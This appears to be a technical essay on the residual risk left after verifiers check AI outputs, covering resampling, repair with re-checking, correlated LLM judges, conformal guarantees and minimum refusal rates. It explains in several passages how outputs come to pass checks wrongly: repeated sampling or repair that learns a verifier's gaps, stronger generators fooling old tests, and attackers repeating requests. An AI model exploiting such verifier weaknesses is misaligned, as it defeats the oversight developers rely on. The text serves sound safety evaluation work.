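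Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains that new test cases and a new verifier guard against different failures. New cases show whether a system has memorised the old ones, but if the same verifier scores them, they won't reveal a trick that works on that verifier in every case. A second verifier can reveal the trick if it doesn't share the weakness.

A held-out verifier also loses its independence with use. If the system samples or repairs again each time the held-out verifier rejects an output, it is searching for outputs that pass both verifiers, including outputs that both wrongly accept. The same happens more slowly when developers adjust n, the feedback or the prompt until the held-out results improve.

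## Residual risk after the check

Three rates determine the residual risk of a system that checks its drafts: the share of drafts that are unsafe, the share of unsafe drafts the verifier passes, and the share of safe drafts it passes.

### From three rates to one risk

Suppose 30 percent of a chatbot's drafts are unsafe, and its verifier passes 5 percent of the unsafe drafts and 95 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 15 of the 300 unsafe ones and 665 of the 700 safe ones pass. So 15 of the 680 accepted drafts, or 2.2 percent, are unsafe.

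Write u for the share of unsafe drafts, f for the false-pass rate and t for the share of safe drafts that pass. A single draft passes with probability

```
s = u × f + (1 − u) × t
```

and a system that draws up to N drafts and releases the first that passes will release an unsafe one with probability

```
(u × f / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]
```

Iyengar proves the matching formula for correct answers. The first factor is the unsafe share of accepted drafts, and it doesn't contain N. Extra draws make the system more likely to release an output, but they don't make that output safer.

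The formula assumes that, for a given request, the drafts are independent and have the same three rates. The verifier's errors can be systematic. A verifier that always misses the name "sodium hypochlorite" still fits the formula, as long as every draft has the same chance of using that name. The assumption fails if the drafts are near-copies, or if the model is given earlier drafts or verdicts before it writes the next one.

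If 99 percent of the drafts for a request are unsafe, the same verifier passes 495 unsafe drafts and 95 safe ones out of 10,000, so 84 percent of the accepted drafts are unsafe.

| Draws allowed | Releases an unsafe output | Releases a safe output | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 74% |
| 20 | 59% | 11% | 30% |
| No limit | 84% | 16% | 0% |

With one draw, the system refuses so often that the verifier looks strict. With twenty draws, the same verifier has twenty chances to make a mistake. A cap on draws therefore limits the harm on hard requests and rarely prevents an answer on easy ones. In the first case, five draws produce an answer 99.7 percent of the time. However, the cap is a weak defence against an attacker who can repeat the request, because twenty separate requests with one draw each produce at least one unsafe answer 64 percent of the time.

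### Late acceptances are riskier

A system usually doesn't know whether a request is easy or hard, but each rejection is evidence that it is hard. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on programs. They used the unit tests from two coding benchmarks as the verifier, then ran much larger hidden test suites to find wrong programs that had passed. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks dropped out early, leaving the hard ones.

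They also describe this with a simple model fitted to Llama 3.1 8B. It treats 58 percent of the tasks as easy, with 87 percent of drafts correct, and the rest as hard, with 13 percent correct. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On these figures, a program that passes is wrong 16 percent of the time if it was the first attempt, 42 percent if it was the second, and 58 percent if it was the third.

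How many attempts are worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct output is worth 1, an unsafe or wrong one costs c, and a refusal is worth 0. Another attempt pays only if the risk among the drafts it would accept is below

```
1 / (1 + c)
```

With c = 4, the limit is 20 percent, so the fitted model should get one attempt. In the experiments with real programs, the best number of attempts at this value of c was five or fewer for all four models shown. With c = 10, the best number in the fitted version was zero for almost every model, even though computation was free.

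These models are old, but the rule applies to any verifier. If an unsafe answer does 100 times as much harm as a good answer does good, the acceptable risk is at most about 1 percent. The chatbot with a 2.2 percent risk would then do better to refuse everything until it has a better verifier or generator.

### One repair and a second check

In the first case, the verifier rejects 285 unsafe drafts and 35 safe ones out of 1,000. If the system repairs these drafts, making 80 percent of the unsafe ones safe and leaving the safe ones safe, it produces 263 safe outputs and 57 unsafe ones. The verifier then checks all 320 again.

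If the second check still passes 5 percent of unsafe outputs, about 3 of the 57 get through. Together with the 15 from the first check, that makes 18 unsafe answers out of 933, or 1.9 percent. But the repair may have made unsafe outputs harder for the verifier to catch, for example because the feedback named the forbidden word. If the second check passes 30 percent of the outputs that are still unsafe, about 17 get through and the total rises to 32, or 3.4 percent.

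| Method | Answers per 1,000 requests | Unsafe answers | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 680 | 15 | 2.2% |
| Up to two drafts | 898 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Repair, second check passes 5% of unsafe outputs | 933 | 18 | 1.9% |
| Repair, second check passes 30% of unsafe outputs | 947 | 32 | 3.4% |
| Repair, no second check | 1,000 | 72 | 7.2% |

Whether repair or a second draw is safer depends on whether the verifier's errors on repaired outputs are independent of its errors on drafts. The two methods are equally safe when the second check passes about 10 percent of the outputs that are still unsafe.

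On the hard request, repair can fail much more often and still be safer than selection. If it still fixes 80 percent of the rejected drafts, 7.5 percent of the released answers are unsafe, or 13 percent if the repair has learned the gaps in the check. With selection, 84 percent are unsafe. The 80 percent success rate may be too optimistic, however, if the drafts are unsafe because the model doesn't know about the danger.

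The last row of the table supports checking every repaired output again. Even the compromised second check halves the risk compared with no second check. The check also has to come after all edits, including those meant only to improve the style. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) points out that some systems delete doubtful claims from an answer and then have a language model smooth the remaining text, which can introduce new false claims.

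### A better generator can fool an old check

The false-pass rate depends on both the verifier and the generator, so it can change when a developer upgrades the generator. Stronger models tend to make subtler mistakes. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models on the HumanEval programming problems, the original tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o.

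This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that the passing programs of weaker models were wrong more often. The share of passing programs that are wrong depends on how many wrong programs a model writes, as well as on how often those programs pass. Suppose a weak model gets 90 percent of its programs wrong and a strong one gets 10 percent wrong, with the false-pass rates above and every correct program passing. Then 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong one's, even though the strong model's wrong programs pass more often.

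Upgrading to a chatbot that writes fewer unsafe drafts doesn't always lower the risk that remains after the check. If a new chatbot halves the share of unsafe drafts from 30 to 15 percent, but its unsafe drafts pass the check 15 percent of the time instead of 5, the share of accepted drafts that are unsafe rises from 2.2 to 2.7 percent.

Iyengar found that adjusting the threshold for each generator can correct a verifier that gives a score. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of the wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. With the threshold adjusted so that 90 percent of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, which is what chance would give. A fixed test suite has no threshold to adjust, so the developer has to write new tests. Either way, the developer has to measure the verifier again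 whenever the generator changes.

### Verifiers that fail together

A second verifier would nearly eliminate the risk if its errors were independent of the first's. Suppose both verifiers have the rates from the first case and the system accepts a draft only if both pass it. With independent errors, 0.25 percent of the unsafe drafts would pass both verifiers, and the risk would fall from 2.2 to 0.12 percent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, 2.1 percent of the unsafe drafts pass both, and the risk falls only to about 1 percent.

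That correlation comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another on 1,000 items, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the reference answer. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges into an effective number of independent judges:

```
k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)
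```

Nine judges whose errors correlate at φ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with the 99.99 percent expected under independence.

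People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when the judges chose between two chatbot answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of 3.5 for ten other judges on the same kind of task. It found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model therefore helps, but many of the shared errors remain.

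Polling more judges can make accepted answers less reliable. Iyengar shows that with many candidates, this happens when the extra votes raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, a factor of 1.05, but raised the acceptance of correct answers by a factor of only 1.03. On a set of hard science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. The results differed because most judges accepted many of the wrong mathematics answers, so a majority vote reinforced the mistake.

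A verifier can also share blind spots with the generator. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that a robot's control model and a guardrail built on another large model may have learned from the same data, even if they come from different developers. The guardrail may then fail in the same situations as the model it monitors.

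### What a guarantee covers

Moroncelli and Roveda's guarantee for certified motions holds whatever the critic does, provided that the robot stays within a fixed distance of its predicted position and any moving obstacle stays within a margin of its forecast.

They choose the second margin by **conformal calibration**, which turns past errors into a limit on future ones:

1. Record n episodes of the obstacle's movement and note the largest forecast error in each, suitably scaled.
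2. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the margin.

With 99 recorded episodes and ε = 5 percent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. A new episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its error exceeds the margin at most 5 percent of the time. This bound requires no model of how the obstacle moves, but the new episode must come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The proof also assumes that the robot does not affect how the obstacle moves, whereas a real person may step aside or reach towards the robot.

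The resulting guarantee is

```
chance of a violation  ≤  ε + chance that the robot's own prediction error is too large
```

The calibration limits how often the obstacle leaves its margin, but not how often the robot's prediction error is too large. In a test with 200 simulated episodes and a target of ε = 5 percent, the obstacle left its margin in 4.5 percent of episodes, and the robot's prediction error was too large in 12 percent. Adding these rates gives a bound of about 17 percent on the collision rate. No collisions occurred, so the guarantee was much weaker than the observed performance, mainly because of the robot's prediction error.

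The remaining risk also depends on whether a guarantee covers each step or a whole episode. Margins meant to hold 99 percent of the time at each step failed at least once in more than half of the episodes, because every episode contains many steps.

The certificate also doesn't cover uncertified fallbacks. In 30,000 episodes of Moroncelli and Roveda's pedestrian test, no contact began during a certified motion. With per-step margins and an uncertified edit as the fallback, all 76 contacts began during those edits. With whole-episode margins and braking as the fallback, all 50 contacts came after the robot had stopped, and the proof doesn't cover a person walking into a stationary robot.

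Language-model outputs can also have conformal guarantees. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses labelled outputs to find a confidence threshold above which the error rate meets a target, with an allowance for chance. The error rate among released outputs then meets the target in at least 90 percent of calibrations, but only if later requests resemble the calibration data. When Kotte applied thresholds to other datasets where errors were more common than the target allowed, 14 of 16 transfers missed the target.

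A guarantee can also hold on average while failing badly for one kind of request. Suppose 1 request in 100 is of the hard kind and the system may draw 20 drafts. The system then gives unsafe answers to 2.8 percent of all requests, which meets a 3 percent target, but to 59 percent of hard requests. The method of Emmenegger and colleagues selects whole answers whose combined confidence score exceeds a calibrated threshold, and its guarantee is also an average, taken over requests like those in the calibration set.

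### When nothing passes

Any target for residual risk implies a minimum rate of refusal. Let μ be the share of outputs that are unsafe when they reach the final check, α the target and w the share that the system withholds. At most a share α of the released outputs may be unsafe, and at worst everything withheld is unsafe, so

```
μ ≤ α × (1 − w) + w,   which gives   w ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)
```

Kotte uses this floor to test whether a target is realistic before calibrating. For a target of 2.2 percent, a system that draws once must withhold at least 28 percent of outputs if 30 percent are unsafe, and at least 99 percent if 99 percent are unsafe. The example verifier withholds 32 percent in the first case, close to the minimum, but only 94 percent in the second, so most of what it releases there is unsafe.

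No verifier can go below the minimum refusal rate, but repair can lower that minimum by improving the outputs that reach the check. In the worked example, accepting the drafts that pass the first check and repairing the rest reduces the unsafe share from 30 to 7.2 percent before the second check. The minimum refusal rate falls from 28 to about 5 percent.

Batches in which no candidate passes are a normal outcome, and the system has to plan for them. In Bolla's robot experiments, when the first proposal was unsafe, it was common for none of the candidates to be safe. Lowering the threshold until something passes, or releasing the best of the rejected candidates, removes the protection when the risk is highest. Emmenegger and colleagues give the system a fixed abstaining response that always passes. However, a useless system that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, because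 it releases nothing false, so a report of residual risk should state the refusal rate as well.

Refusing has drawbacks even when the check is fairly good. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent with one attempt per task, filtering its work through a language-model verifier lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the verifier rejected correct solutions and the agent had no second attempt. A machine that refuses to act also needs a safe way to stop. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a quadrotor can't just turn off its motors in flight.

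### Estimating a rare failure

The rates in the worked examples are high enough to measure with a few hundred labelled outputs. Rarer failures require many more, and a test that finds none doesn't prove that the risk is zero.

Suppose a developer labels n independent outputs and finds no unsafe ones. If the true risk is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest risk that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95 percent confidence:

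```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3 / n
```

By the rule of three, if n outputs are tested and none fails, the risk is probably below 3/n. For 300 outputs, that limit is 1 percent. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 outputs without a failure. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

Moroncelli and Roveda report 554 episodes of one task in which every motion passed the certificate and no violations occurred. If the episodes were independent, the rule would put the risk below about 0.5 percent. That bound applies only to episodes that never needed the fallback, not to the whole system.

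Reusing test cases makes a sample look larger than it is. The 30,000 pedestrian episodes came from running 20 versions of the controller on the same 1,500 combinations of policy and scenario. Dividing 3 by 30,000 would give a limit of 0.01 percent, but 1,500 independent cases support a limit no lower than 0.2 percent. Similarly, a chatbot test that draws 100 answers to each of 50 requests provides little information about how the chatbot handles other requests, though it measures those 50 well.

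The safety labels have to come from something other than the verifier under test, because every released output has already passed that verifier. If human reviewers catch only half of the unsafe outputs and find none among n released outputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of unsafe outputs is about 6/n instead of 3/n.

When failures are very rare, it can take less work to measure the false-pass rate directly. Suppose about 1 draft in 100 is unsafe, and the developer runs the verifier on 300 drafts known to be unsafe. If it rejects them all, its false-pass rate is probably below 1 percent, and the residual risk is below roughly 1 in 10,000. The 300 drafts have to resemble the unsafe drafts that the generator writes, since a verifier could reject 300 recipes that mention bleach and still pass every recipe that calls it sodium hypochlorite. For a system with repair, the developer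 also needs a set of repaired outputs that are still unsafe. Without it, the developer can't tell whether the second check passes 5 percent of such outputs or 30 percent.
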